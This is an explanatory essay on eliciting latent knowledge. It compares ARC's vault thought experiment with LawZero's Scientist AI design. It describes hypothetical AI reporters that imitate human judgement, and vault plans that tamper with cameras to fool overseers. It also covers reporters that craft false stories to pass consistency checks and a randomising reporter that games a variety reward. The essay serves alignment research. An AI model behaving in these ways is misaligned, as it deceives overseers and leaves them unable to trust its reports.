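# Whether an AI trained to explain human statements reports its own beliefs or imitates human judgement

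## The question: two ways to answer "is it true?"

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including things its trainers cannot check. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) gave the problem its standard form in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, the first technical report of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They pointed out that a system can do well in training by either of two methods. It can answer a question from its own best understanding of the world, or it can work out what a person would answer and give that. The two methods give the same answers wherever the trainers can check.

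The distinction matters for a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own and would only estimate how probable statements about the world are. It would learn from records of who said what, infer which claims are true, and answer questions about the truth. ELK gives a reason to doubt that the system's answers would be about the truth.

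### The guarded vault

ARC's example is a building called the SmartVault, which holds a diamond. It has a camera and many sensors and actuators for stopping thieves, but the system is too complicated for the owner to operate, so the owner has an AI control the actuators. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People rate some of these predicted videos, another model learns to predict the ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted video that model scores highest.

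The video can look fine to the owner even when the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might swap the diamond for a fake or feed the camera a false picture, and a search for good-looking videos will find such sequences as readily as ones that keep the diamond safe. But the predictor predicted the footage correctly, and it could hardly have done so without representing the trick somewhere in its computation.

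More cameras would help up to a point, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan might fool all the cameras at once. They also dislike having the owner keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announces a contest for solutions, describes a worse case. The tampering cuts the camera and the actuators off from the world and substitutes a convincing simulation, and nothing the humans do afterwards will reveal that anything is wrong.

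The obvious remedy is to ask the AI. ARC imagines adding an extra output to the predictor, called a reporter, that uses the predictor's computation about what is going on to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on questions whose answers they know. They therefore let a weak AI run the vault, so that a person can follow its plans and easily spot its attempts at tampering, and they reward the reporter for correct answers. They hope the reporter will keep answering correctly once a stronger AI takes over.

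Two different reporters would pass this training. A *direct reporter* (ARC calls it a "direct translator") answers from the predictor's model of the world. The predictor might keep track of what lies at every point in space, while the owner thinks in terms like "inside the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The direct reporter finds the diamond's position in that model and describes it in the owner's terms. ARC describes this as giving what the human should believe. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the video from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

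Here is how they answer the question about the pedestal:

| What happens | What the camera shows | What a person concludes | Direct reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the robber | Diamond on the pedestal | It is there | Yes | Yes |
| The robber takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | It is gone | No | No |
| The robber leaves a perfect fake | Diamond on the pedestal | It is there | No | Yes |

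Nobody can reliably label the perfect fake for the training data, because the people who write the labels would get it wrong. The two reporters behave identically on everything else, so they have the same loss (the error score that training reduces). Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which reporter training would find, and the possibility that it would find the human simulator is enough to worry them. ARC says that such situations "may or may not come up in practice", and wants a method that works even if they do.

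For a model to count as knowing better than its answer suggests, ARC requires that it understand the question, that its answer be unambiguously wrong, and that it know the answer is wrong. The best evidence of that knowledge is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while denying that the event took place. The human simulator in the vault meets all of these conditions. It can predict human sentences about diamonds and rooms, so it has what it needs to understand the question, but it still gives the wrong answer because it computes the answer from the video.

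The same problem arises without cameras. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give the case of an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct from a human engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may have learned to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. These predictions differ only when the code has flaws too subtle for the engineer to catch. They use the broader term "evaluation simulator" because something other than a person may check the answers. ARC's original pair of terms is still in use, for instance in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), a proposal for getting models to generalise to better oversight than they had in training.

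### Some terms from probability

A *latent variable* is a quantity that does not appear in the data and must be inferred from it. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that reads weather reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and has to say whether the sun was shining. No instrument recorded the sunshine, but sunshine affects the readings, so they are evidence about it.

Whether a quantity is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was a latent variable for astronomers who had inferred its position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in September 1846. Two observers with the same data can also differ in what they can work out from it. If a drone streams laser range data to its operator, the drone's AI may recover the shapes of nearby objects while the operator sees only a cloud of points. ELK concerns quantities that are latent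 for whoever is asking.

A *prior* is the set of probabilities a person assigns before looking at the data. Someone who knows that readings at a weather station average 10°C, with a standard deviation of 5°C, will think 12°C is more likely than 25°C before opening today's report.

A *posterior* is the set of probabilities that follows from the prior and the data by Bayes' rule. Suppose half of all days are sunny, and the thermometer reads "warm" on 80% of sunny days and 20% of dull ones. After a warm reading, the probability of sunshine is

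0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

The sunshine is still unobserved, but the reading has moved its probability from 50% to 80%.

*Description length* is the number of bits it takes to state a hypothesis in some fixed language. "Heads and tails alternate a million times" fits on one line, whereas a typical record of a million real coin tosses takes about a million bits. A *simplicity prior* gives more weight to hypotheses with short descriptions, and in its usual form each extra bit halves the weight. A hypothesis with a short description can still take an enormous amount of computation to run, as in ARC's example of a simulation described by simple physical laws.

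Bayes' rule shows why the vault is a hard case. It multiplies the prior odds of two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the data. If the direct reporter and the human simulator give the same answer in every checkable case, that ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If the human simulator's description is ten bits shorter, a simplicity prior favours it by 2¹⁰, or about a thousand to one, and a million more checkable examples will not change those odds. If the direct reporter's description is ten bits shorter, the prior favours it by the same amount. Real training only loosely resembles Bayes' rule, but it is still true that examples on which both methods agree provide no evidence for one over the other.

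### Truthfulness and honesty

An answer is *truthful* if it is true and *honest* if it states what the speaker believes. Friedl and colleagues define honesty more precisely, calling an answer honest if no other answer is more probable according to the speaker's own model of the world.

An honest answer can be false. If a novel trick completely fools a vault AI, it will say that the diamond is safe because it believes so. A dishonest answer can also be true. Suppose a vault AI wrongly believes that a thief has switched the diamond, and its reporter is a human simulator. The reporter will correctly say that the diamond is there, because a person watching the video would say so, even though the AI believes otherwise.

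The goal of ELK is honesty because no system with limited information can guarantee that it is right about everything, while any system that has beliefs can report them. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, an agent that is capable enough and well enough placed to guess the answer will be truthful exactly when it is honest. They also define a policy as honest only if every answer it gives is honest. A human simulator usually gives honest answers, in both the vault and code examples, but it fails this definition because of the rare cases in which people would be mistaken.

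LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio created to build Scientist AI, uses "honest" in a somewhat different sense. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) defines honest as calibrated, fair and non-strategic. A calibrated forecaster's 80% predictions come true about 80% of the time. A non-strategic forecaster bases its answers on its prior, its data and the kind of model it is, and gives no weight to their consequences. A system that is honest in this sense can still be wrong if it has too little data or started from a bad prior.

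That is a demanding standard, but having no strategy does not by itself solve the vault problem. A system with no aims could give perfectly calibrated probabilities for what people would conclude, and those would mislead anyone who took them for probabilities of the truth. LawZero's researchers know this, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* cites ELK to make the point that careful, calibrated inference does not rule out deception and bias if the system only predicts what appears in its data.

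### The proposal, and what its answers would report

The remedy is to make the system reason about what explains its training data. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in a training text, we know only that someone wrote it. Bengio and colleagues would record it as a *communication act*, a statement of the form "author A wrote X", with its source and date. They reserve a second form, *factual syntax*, for measurements, executed computations and proofs, and for hypotheses about the world whose truth nobody has observed. When the system explains why A wrote X, it must consider the latent variable "X is true" as a possible explanation, alongside others such as A's motives. After training, a component called the Predictor gives a probability for any statement put to it. Users can find out what a person would say by asking in communication-act syntax, while factual syntax should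 give them "what the AI really thinks", as Bengio (2025) puts it in the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*.

The weak point is the phrase "X is true", because training could attach it to either of two hidden quantities. Both could help to explain why A wrote X. One is the *truth variable*, which holds whether X is true, and the other is the *belief variable*, which holds what people with the available evidence would conclude about X. People tend to write what they believe, and their beliefs about most everyday subjects are right, so the two variables nearly always have the same value. In the cases that matter most, nobody has observed whether X is true, so nobody can correct the Predictor when it gets the answer wrong.

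Suppose the tampered vault's records together point to a theft that no human has noticed, and a user asks the Predictor in factual syntax whether the diamond is on the pedestal. The Predictor might return 3% if the statement has come to stand for the truth variable, or 97% if it has come to stand for the belief variable. The user's words are the same in both cases, and neither answer need involve any intention to deceive. Bengio and colleagues accept that the wording alone cannot settle which variable is meant. They say that the wider pattern of evidence has to anchor the meaning of a statement in factual syntax, and that their design only partially mitigates ELK. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training method of a certain broad kind can guarantee an honest system, and they say that their results also cover Scientist AI.

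The question is whether the answer reports the truth variable or the belief variable. Bengio and colleagues argue that it would report the truth variable, which would make the answers the model's own beliefs. Their reasons are that one fact can explain many people's statements at once, and that ordinary language keeps its meaning when applied to claims nobody has checked. On the opposing view, which extends ARC's argument to Scientist AI, the answers would be a model of human judgement, because the belief variable can explain the same records at least as well. Bengio defends a third position in his talk. He argues that the system might withhold some of what it knows, but that people could trust any confident answer it gave, and that this is enough for safety.

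## The case that the answers are the model's own beliefs

A language model learns to continue text, so a false sentence that many people write becomes a likely continuation. Scientist AI would instead learn to explain why people wrote the sentence. Bengio and colleagues argue that this makes the system estimate whether the sentence is true, because the truth of a claim is often part of the reason people make it. If the argument holds, the system's answers report its own beliefs.

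The argument goes back to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which describes a design where a world model generates theories to explain the data and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. That paper makes the case without equations. The fullest statement is now *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (version of July 14, 2026). It divides the work between the Predictor and a second component called the Explainer, defines the probabilities that training should approach, and lists the assumptions the argument depends on.

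### One claim, from web page to answer

Bengio and colleagues take an example from the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ contains the sentence "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²". The Society offers this in place of gravity, claiming that when someone drops a ball, the ground rises to meet it.

Before training, a program sorts every source into communication acts and factual syntax, a step called *contextualisation*. The sentence about the Earth becomes the record "The Flat Earth Society FAQ stated in 2025: X", which is true whatever the shape of the Earth. The source and date on each record let the system learn which sources are reliable. The program also handles text that makes no claim. "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said "Hello!", and "Red is the best color" becomes a record of someone's preference. The program treats every record as a communication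 act unless it clearly qualifies for factual syntax, so even a scientific theory enters the data as something its authors stated.

Contextualisation keeps the system from believing a claim just because people repeat it. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an Internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". An ordinary language model trained on that text would assert it, and every further copy would make the problem harder to fix. In the contextualised data, each copy is recorded as something somebody wrote, so it mainly improves the system's understanding of the people who write such things. But a system could understand those people very well without forming an opinion about the Earth, so it also needs a reason to form one.

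The Explainer is a generative model that takes a query, such as whether the Society's FAQ contains X, and proposes a small set of unobserved statements that might help explain the answer. It might propose that the Society's members believe the Earth is flat, or that they needed an alternative to gravity. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Bengio said that the best explanation of many flat-Earth claims may be that the people making them belong to a group that holds false beliefs for psychological and cultural reasons.

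The Explainer only selects which statements to consider, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. Fornasiere and colleagues compare this to proof systems in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. The Explainer can therefore produce misleading arguments without doing much damage, as long as the Predictor assesses them neutrally.

Without a constraint, the Explainer might generate only psychological explanations for a statement that the Earth is accelerating upward, and the system would never evaluate whether the statement is true. Bengio and colleagues prevent this with Requirement 4.6, which requires the Explainer to include the truth of any asserted claim among its latent variables, alongside any other explanations it generates. As Bengio explained to 80,000 Hours, this forces the network to assign the claim a probability, but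 not to accept it as true.

Requirement 4.6 matters most in subjects with few verified records. Bengio's examples include psychology, history and what people want, where almost all the evidence is what people have said, much of it contradictory. Without the requirement, the training data might use factual syntax only for measurements, program outputs and proofs. The network would then not have been trained to apply that syntax to a question about history, and its answer might mean very little.

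The Predictor now gives a probability for X, and it also gives the probability that the Society would make the claim if X were true and if X were false. Write R for the record that the Society made the claim. With X as the only latent variable, the probability of the record is

P(R) = P(X) × P(R | X) + P(not X) × P(R | not X).

With many latent variables there are too many combinations to add up, so the system samples some of them and averages the results.

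Training then adjusts the network. A *gradient* gives the direction in which to change a network's parameters to reduce its error most quickly. Bengio and colleagues do not prescribe an exact error score. They require one whose only minimum is the posterior given the whole dataset. The simplest way to see what returns to the Predictor is to imagine training that raises the probability of records that actually occurred. In the formula above, a small increase in P(X) changes P(R) in proportion to

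P(R | X) − P(R | not X).

A statement is evidence for a claim only to the extent that its author would be more likely to make the statement if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose the Predictor starts with a 10% probability for X and thinks the Society would publish the claim with probability 0.9 whether or not it is true. The difference is zero, so the record leaves P(X) at 10%, and a thousand copies of the page would leave it there too. Now suppose that a geophysics institute makes the same claim, and would do so with probability 0.9 if X were true but only 0.05 if it were false. Bayes' rule gives

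0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.67,

and the probability rises from 10% to 67%. The gradient also reaches the conditional probabilities, which is how the Predictor would learn that the institute's statements depend on the facts more than the Society's do.

Measurements also affect X. Gravity is about 9.78 m/s² at the equator and 9.83 m/s² at the poles, whereas a flat Earth accelerating upward in one piece would produce the same reading everywhere. Bengio and colleagues expect the posterior probability of the Society's claim to be negligible because it does not fit most of the data.

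After training, a user can enter X in factual syntax. The same string served as a latent variable during training, so the Predictor should return the low probability it learned to give X then. If the user instead asks whether the Society's FAQ stated X in 2025, the Predictor should return a probability close to 1.

The Predictor can answer in one pass through the network, or more slowly, by averaging over latent statements that the Explainer proposes. *Latent Coherence* (2026) points out that the two methods should agree in a well-trained Predictor, because the law of total probability requires it. The formula for P(R) is a simple case of that law. This agreement matters to the claim that the Predictor reports beliefs, because if its answer depended on how someone broke the question up, it would be hard to say which answer was its belief.

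Requirement 4.6 guarantees that a variable with the right name takes part in training. The network could still explain what people say without using that variable, or could use it to represent something other than whether X is true. Bengio and colleagues make a separate assumption to deal with each possibility.

### Why the truth of a claim would help to explain it

A causal model specifies which variables influence which others, and how. Assumption 4.10, which Bengio and colleagues call "factual latent dominance", is that, with enough data, those of the system's causal models with most of the posterior probability will typically include unobserved facts about the world, and that these facts will play a central part in explaining the records.

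The main argument for this view is that facts usually help cause the statements people make about them. A chemist puts a compound in water, watches it dissolve, and writes that it is soluble. The compound's solubility affected what she saw, and therefore what she believed and wrote. A causal model that includes the solubility can predict that a chemist in another country will write the same thing next year. A model that treats each statement as unexplained has no basis for that prediction, so it assigns a lower probability to the actual records.

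A single fact can also replace many separate explanations. Suppose there are ten reports on each of 100 compounds, each stating whether the compound dissolves. Half the compounds dissolve, and nine in ten reports are right. If nothing connects the reports, recording them takes one bit each, or 1,000 bits. With a latent variable for each compound's solubility, it takes 100 bits to list which compounds dissolve and about 469 bits to identify the mistaken reports. That makes about 569 bits, plus those needed to describe how reports depend on solubility. A simplicity prior overwhelmingly favors a description that is several hundred bits shorter.

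Facts also constrain one another in a way that assertions do not. "The Earth is flat" and "the Earth is round" cannot both be true, but one person can say the first and another the second. Once the system gives a high probability to a round Earth, it has to adjust its probabilities for claims about time zones, shipping routes and lunar eclipses to match. Evidence about eclipses can then change the probability it gives to a claim about shipping. Bengio and colleagues think this need for consistency across the whole dataset favours explanations in terms of facts.

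These are good reasons to expect a model that includes facts to do better than one that takes statements as given, but weaker reasons to expect the truth variable to be chosen over the belief variable. Bengio and colleagues count any property of the world other than a communication act as factual, and what a group of people believes is such a property. Assumption 4.10 could therefore be correct even if shared beliefs provided much of the explanation. The word "typically" also allows exceptions, and ELK is about exceptional cases such as the perfect fake in the vault.

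### Why the words would keep their meaning

In their mathematics, Bengio and colleagues give every statement a variable that, by definition, equals 1 when the statement is true. A neural network has no access to this definition. It learns to assign numbers to strings of text, so its builders need some other reason to think that the number for "the diamond is on the pedestal" will be about the diamond.

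Assumption 4.11 is that, with enough contextualised data and computing power, the Predictor will have *semantic coverage* of the statements that matter. That is, it will not confidently rule out a statement's intended meaning unless the data logically warrant it. If more than one meaning remains possible, the ambiguity should make the Predictor less certain.

In the tampered vault example, where the truth variable gave 3% and the belief variable 97%, a Predictor that weighted the two readings equally would return 50%. The owner still wouldn't know where the diamond was, but she would not be falsely reassured. Semantic coverage permits this answer and rules out a confident 97% based on the wrong reading. Semantic coverage is a weaker condition than perfect understanding and is close to the epistemic caution on which Bengio's fallback position relies.

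Part of the support for Assumption 4.11 comes from existing language models, which already handle meaning well in many ways. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could in principle match them, because contextualisation adds information to the text without removing any. One could even use it for ordinary next-word prediction by giving it the beginning of a sentence, asking for the probability that the next word is "cat", and doing the same for every other word. But they accept that fluency is not enough, because a network could use language skilfully while its factual syntax stood for something its builders did not intend.

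The main argument for this view is *semantic anchoring*. A statement in factual syntax has to help explain many different records, including paraphrases, translations, measurements, and claims by people with different interests in different periods. It also has to fit with the statements it implies and those it contradicts. The same words name both the latent fact and the content of what people assert, so the simplest thing for the network to learn is one representation that serves for both. If the network gave the words a different, hidden meaning, it would need a longer description and would have to predict the records better to make up for the extra length.

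Suppose the network used the Society's claim X, in factual syntax, to mean "the Flat Earth Society believes X". The probability of X would then be close to 1. But X implies that gravity is the same at the equator and the poles, and the measurements contradict that. X also conflicts with "The Earth orbits the Sun", which Bengio and colleagues give as an example of a verified fact. To keep this meaning, the network would need a special rule that cancelled these implications for X but not for other statements about the Earth. The rule would take up space without improving any predictions.

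Anchoring works well against a meaning this eccentric. The meaning "well-informed people would conclude X" is harder to exclude. Well-informed people read the same measurements, and their conclusions mostly obey the same implications and survive translation just as well. Bengio and colleagues argue that a divergent meaning would carry a penalty, but they do not estimate its size for a meaning that diverges so rarely.

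Their remaining argument is that language is compositional, meaning that people understand new sentences because they know the words and how to combine them. Someone who has learned "diamond", "on" and "pedestal" from things she can see also understands the claim that a diamond is on a pedestal in a sealed room. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise expect the reuse of words in many contexts to anchor the meanings of the system's variables. If the Predictor learns language this way, its factual syntax should carry over from subjects with plenty of measurements to subjects where it has only testimony. Bengio and colleagues add that this requires the network to learn and respect the anchoring constraints. Where the anchoring is weak, they want the system to express uncertainty or decline to answer.

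### How this differs from telling a language model to state only truths

Bengio argues in his interview with 80,000 Hours that instructing an existing language model to "only state truths" may call up a different persona, but the user still gets what a person would say. For a model that has learned to continue text, the instruction is just more text. The most suitable continuation may be the answer of an honest expert, who will be wrong wherever honest experts are wrong. In the vault example, an honest expert who sees only the video will say that the diamond is safe.

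A language model assigns probabilities to the words that might come next, but these also reflect how people tend to write rather than how likely a statement is to be true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030". The Predictor takes the whole sentence and returns a number such as 0.05, which is supposed to be the probability of rain. A language model can also be asked for a percentage, but on Bengio's account its answer would again be what a person might write.

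Companies also train current models to give answers that people like. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release for the July paper, identifies this second stage as another source of trouble, because training for approval can reward flattery and deception. Instructions given at the time of use do not undo that training. Scientist AI's training would never depend on the effects of its answers, so it would never reward the system for pleasing a user.

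Factual syntax and instructions are both markers in the text, but factual syntax may work better because the Predictor has to use it from the start of training to explain its data. A user adds an instruction only after a language model has learned to predict text. Whenever the Predictor explains why someone made a claim, it must give the claim itself a probability, and that probability affects how well it predicts the record. This is a reason to expect the marked statements to carry information about the world, but it is only as strong as Assumptions 4.10 and 4.11. If shared beliefs explained the records just as well, the marker could come to mean "what an expert would conclude", and the user would again get an honest expert's judgement instead of the Predictor's own beliefs.

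Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor from scratch, although they say that experiments fine-tuning a pretrained language model on contextualised data could provide evidence for their approach. Training from scratch avoids inheriting habits of imitation, but it also means that the evidence about existing language models' grasp of meaning comes from systems trained differently. They argue that the architectures, data and computing power used for existing models should suffice for the Predictor, but acknowledge that they have not verified this by experiment.

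### What LawZero has not yet shown

Bengio and colleagues use the words "theorem" and "proposition" only for results that follow deductively from their definitions and requirements. They treat factual latent dominance and semantic coverage as assumptions, and say that anyone who builds a Scientist AI should test them where possible.

They suggest testing for factual latent dominance by looking at what the Explainer proposes, and by comparing the Predictor's answers about a claim with its answers about who asserts it. To test for semantic coverage, researchers could use pairs of questions that differ only in syntax, or check whether an answer stays the same when the question is paraphrased or translated. They could also try factual syntax on kinds of statement that appeared in training mostly as things people said.

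Some of these tests would catch crude failures but miss the one ELK is about. A variable for what well-informed people would conclude should give stable answers under paraphrase and translation, and it would differ from a variable for what some particular person said. To tell it apart from the truth variable, researchers need questions that they know the answer to but that the people in the training data would get wrong.

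Bengio and colleagues prove that, with enough data and computing power, the Predictor can be made to approach the ideal posterior's confident judgements on statements it has not seen, provided those statements are observable and their truth follows deductively from the observed data. They point out that most statements are not like this. The diamond's location, for instance, may be strongly supported by the sensor records without following from them. For uncertain statements, they argue that the Predictor's probabilities will still come close to the posterior's. Here they assume convergence to the posterior and rely on Assumption 4.11 for the meaning of the statements.

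Contextualisation is also unfinished. The paper gives requirements for the program that sorts the records but no algorithm, and LawZero's examples suggest that the sorting will be difficult. LawZero lists "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" among its factual statements. Yet the July paper classes scientific theories as communication acts when people communicate them, and nobody can measure the causal link between smoking and cancer as directly as a temperature. Somebody has to decide how much evidence a claim needs before it counts as a factual statement rather than a communication act.

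Mistakes in this sorting could seriously distort the Predictor's beliefs. The Predictor can infer that the author of a false claim was wrong if the claim is recorded as a communication act, but if it is recorded in factual syntax, the Predictor treats it as an observed truth and has to fit its other beliefs around it. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare, and recommend data-quality checks and more cautious answers where safety is at stake.

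They also say that ELK is "not fully resolved". Their design gives access to what the Predictor can express in statements, but the network might contain other beliefs that never reach the Explainer. They maintain that their safety argument holds even if it does.

LawZero does not appear to have released a trained Scientist AI on which anyone could check these claims. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that the work was under way and that LawZero was evaluating each component in turn. On July 27 LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and evaluate the core components at scale. LawZero's research page includes experiments on whether existing language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no results from a trained Predictor. The July paper seems to be the latest version of the argument. Outside LawZero, *Latent Coherence*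 tests whether current frontier models' probabilities satisfy the law of total probability when the models have to infer the latent variable from evidence. The test can measure how far these models are from the coherence that the Predictor needs. It can't show whether Scientist AI's training would produce that coherence, because the models have had none of that training.

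## The case that the answers model human judgement

An AI can have an accurate, coherent model of the world and still answer questions the way people would. ARC assumes the accurate model, and its argument is only about the step from that model to an answer in human language. Scientist AI needs such a step too, because its Predictor has to attach some internal quantity to a sentence like "the diamond is on the pedestal". On this view, training could easily make that quantity a forecast of human opinion.

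### Two models of the same room

To make the argument precise, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the vault's predictor uses a *Bayes net*, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. One variable might be the voltage on a wire, and another whether the diamond is in the room. The predictor starts from the first part of the video and the planned actions, works out probabilities for everything else, and uses them to predict the rest of the video.

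The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net. They watch the whole video, infer the values of the variables in that net, and use those values to answer questions. Gradient descent selected the predictor's variables because they predict video well, so none of them is guaranteed to match a human concept.

The direct reporter translates the predictor's variables into human ones. The human simulator carries over only the actions and the video, and fills in the rest of the human net as a person would. The two have the same loss if every label is right, but if the labellers make a mistake, the human simulator copies it and gets a lower loss. Christiano and colleagues concede that simulating a human is in a sense the correct way to produce these labels, since the labels are human judgements.

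Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an account for general readers, compares the choice between the two methods to a coin flip. ARC's report examines which method would be easier to learn.

### Why imitation might be simpler

The direct reporter seems simpler at first. Even to answer a single question, a human simulator has to contain the whole human model of the world and a procedure for reasoning with it. A direct reporter needs only a definition, in the predictor's terms, of each concept in the question. This suggests penalizing complexity during training. One could also train a separate reporter for a single narrow topic, such as where diamonds are, so that it needs very few definitions.

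The human model stays the same size however powerful the predictor becomes, but translation becomes more complex as the predictor's variables get further from human ones. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents the world as solid objects, the translation needs a fairly short definition of a person. The definition is longer if the predictor represents molecules, and longer still for atoms and then fields.

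Suppose it takes 10 million bits to describe the human model and how to reason with it, and 1 million bits to describe the translation from a predictor that represents the world as solid objects. The penalty then favours the direct reporter. If the predictor's representation is less like ours and the translation takes 50 million bits, the penalty favours the human simulator, and a stronger penalty increases that advantage.

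Christiano and colleagues don't think the physics example is realistic, and they point out that it can't go on forever because the physical world has finite complexity. They worry more about messy mismatches, where the predictor's workings don't correspond to any concept a person would recognise. In 2021 they could already point to language models whose internal computations researchers only partly understood.

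The complexity argument is enough for a counterexample under ARC's rules. ARC's researchers treat the problem as a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker describes a situation in which the method fails. The situation must be one that could arise, but the breaker doesn't have to show that it is likely. So the argument shows that a simplicity penalty might select the human simulator, but not how often it would.

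### More capable labellers

The builder can try to get labels that a human simulator would get wrong. Christiano and colleagues consider letting a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then write the labels. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42, and exploits 9. An observer checks for 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer will give the wrong answer, and training will correct it.

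Training could correct a reporter's errors by making it better at imitating human judgement. A reporter that reasons like a very thorough person, who checks a plan for each of a hundred weaknesses, would match the operator's labels. It would still miss an attack that relied on something no human knew, such as an obscure fact about transistors that lets a plan corrupt the computer's memory under conditions that look harmless.

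AI assistants could teach people about transistors. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these assistants are honest and work well, so that the labels come from people who understand far more than anyone does today. The reporter could then imitate those people. But they would still lack some of the predictor's knowledge if gradient descent can learn some things more efficiently than any process of explanation can teach them. Christiano and colleagues compare this to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A future version might take much less compute to train than a model that could explain why a given protein folds as it does. People could instead adopt the predictor's own model, but this would fail if that model did not include diamonds or robbers.

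In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ideas, described in its *ELK prize results*. Some entrants suggested training on the judgements of a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that the reporter would extrapolate to the truth. But if the training data come from evaluators 1 to 10, the reporter might learn to imitate evaluator 15, who is more careful than any of them. A good enough trick would still fool that evaluator. Scientist AI's records also come from people with varying expertise, so "what a better expert would say" is a natural pattern for it to learn.

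### Penalties on how the reporter works

It might be possible to distinguish the two reporters by their internal workings even if their behaviour can't separate them. The human simulator has to run the human model for every question, while the direct reporter can reuse inferences the predictor has already made. A limit on computation might therefore favour the direct reporter.

Translation can also be slow. Christiano and colleagues imagine a predictor with 10¹³ variables, where answering almost any question means looking at a large number of them. Simulating a person takes the same effort whatever the predictor's size. It could be very hard if, for example, the person had to work out the contents of an encrypted message, but the predictor might not be able to do that either. The penalty helps only if the training questions call for reasoning that the predictor has already done and that would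 take a lot of computation to repeat in human terms. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a clever dataset with this property, and they considered this remedy much more promising than the earlier ones.

A related idea uses the order in which the predictor computes things. Suppose a robber steals the diamond behind a fake screen, which later rips in view of the camera. The direct reporter can answer that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has inferred the theft. The human simulator can answer only after the predictor has inferred whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person will believe. Training could therefore penalise reporters for reading variables that the predictor computes late, downstream of the theft.

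But sometimes what people will believe is determined before the facts are. Suppose the robber first tampers with the camera so that it will always show the diamond, and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. After the tampering, the predictor can infer that people will think the diamond is safe, even though the theft hasn't happened yet. A reporter could therefore finish before the direct reporter by answering "yes" as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is.

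Many contest entries were variations on this idea. Some penalised the reporter for reading more variables, and others penalised it if a second network could reconstruct the video from those variables. The Alignment Research Center replied that a small set of variables may be enough to determine what people will believe without determining what is true. Other entrants proposed detecting the human simulator by checking whether its internal activity helped another network predict human behaviour. This check would fail if the reporter did the same calculation in a scrambled form that no other network could use. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating, it may remain simpler even with the scrambling.

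### Consistency checks and varied answers

A human simulator evaluates each video separately. If two plans involve nearly the same actions but the tampering is visible in only one plan's video, the simulator reports tampering only for that plan, and a person comparing the answers might get suspicious.

One prizewinning proposal was to make the reporter's answers change smoothly between similar situations. The Alignment Research Center illustrates it with a robber who puts a screen in front of the camera faster each time, taking one second, then half a second, then a quarter. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames. The direct reporter gives much the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". To penalise the switch, the trainers need to be able to tell that the two situations are similar, and the predictor's internal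 state may not show this. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, inserting the word "not" changes the state only slightly, even though the state now describes a very different world.

More generally, a reporter might learn to give a false story that passes every consistency check. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a story always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. The reporter would also have to find that story without too much computation. They think it may be able to when the checks depend mostly on what people understand, but they describe the argument as "very far from watertight" and say some consistency check may well give the direct reporter a large advantage.

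Another approach is to reward reporters whose answers are harder to predict, or change more when the predictor's state changes. The human simulator always gives the same answer for the same video, even when the truth differs. The Alignment Research Center counters with a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a *random seed*, the arbitrary number from which a computer generates random-looking choices. This reporter estimates how likely a person would think each possible situation is, and uses the seed to pick one.

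Suppose 10,000 videos look alike, and a person who saw any of them would be 95% sure that the diamond was safe, but thieves took it in 500 cases. The direct reporter answers "no" in those 500, and the ordinary human simulator never does. The randomising reporter also answers "no" about 500 times, so its answers vary just as much, but on average only 25 of those cases are real thefts. It therefore earns the reward for variety without reporting any of the predictor's information.

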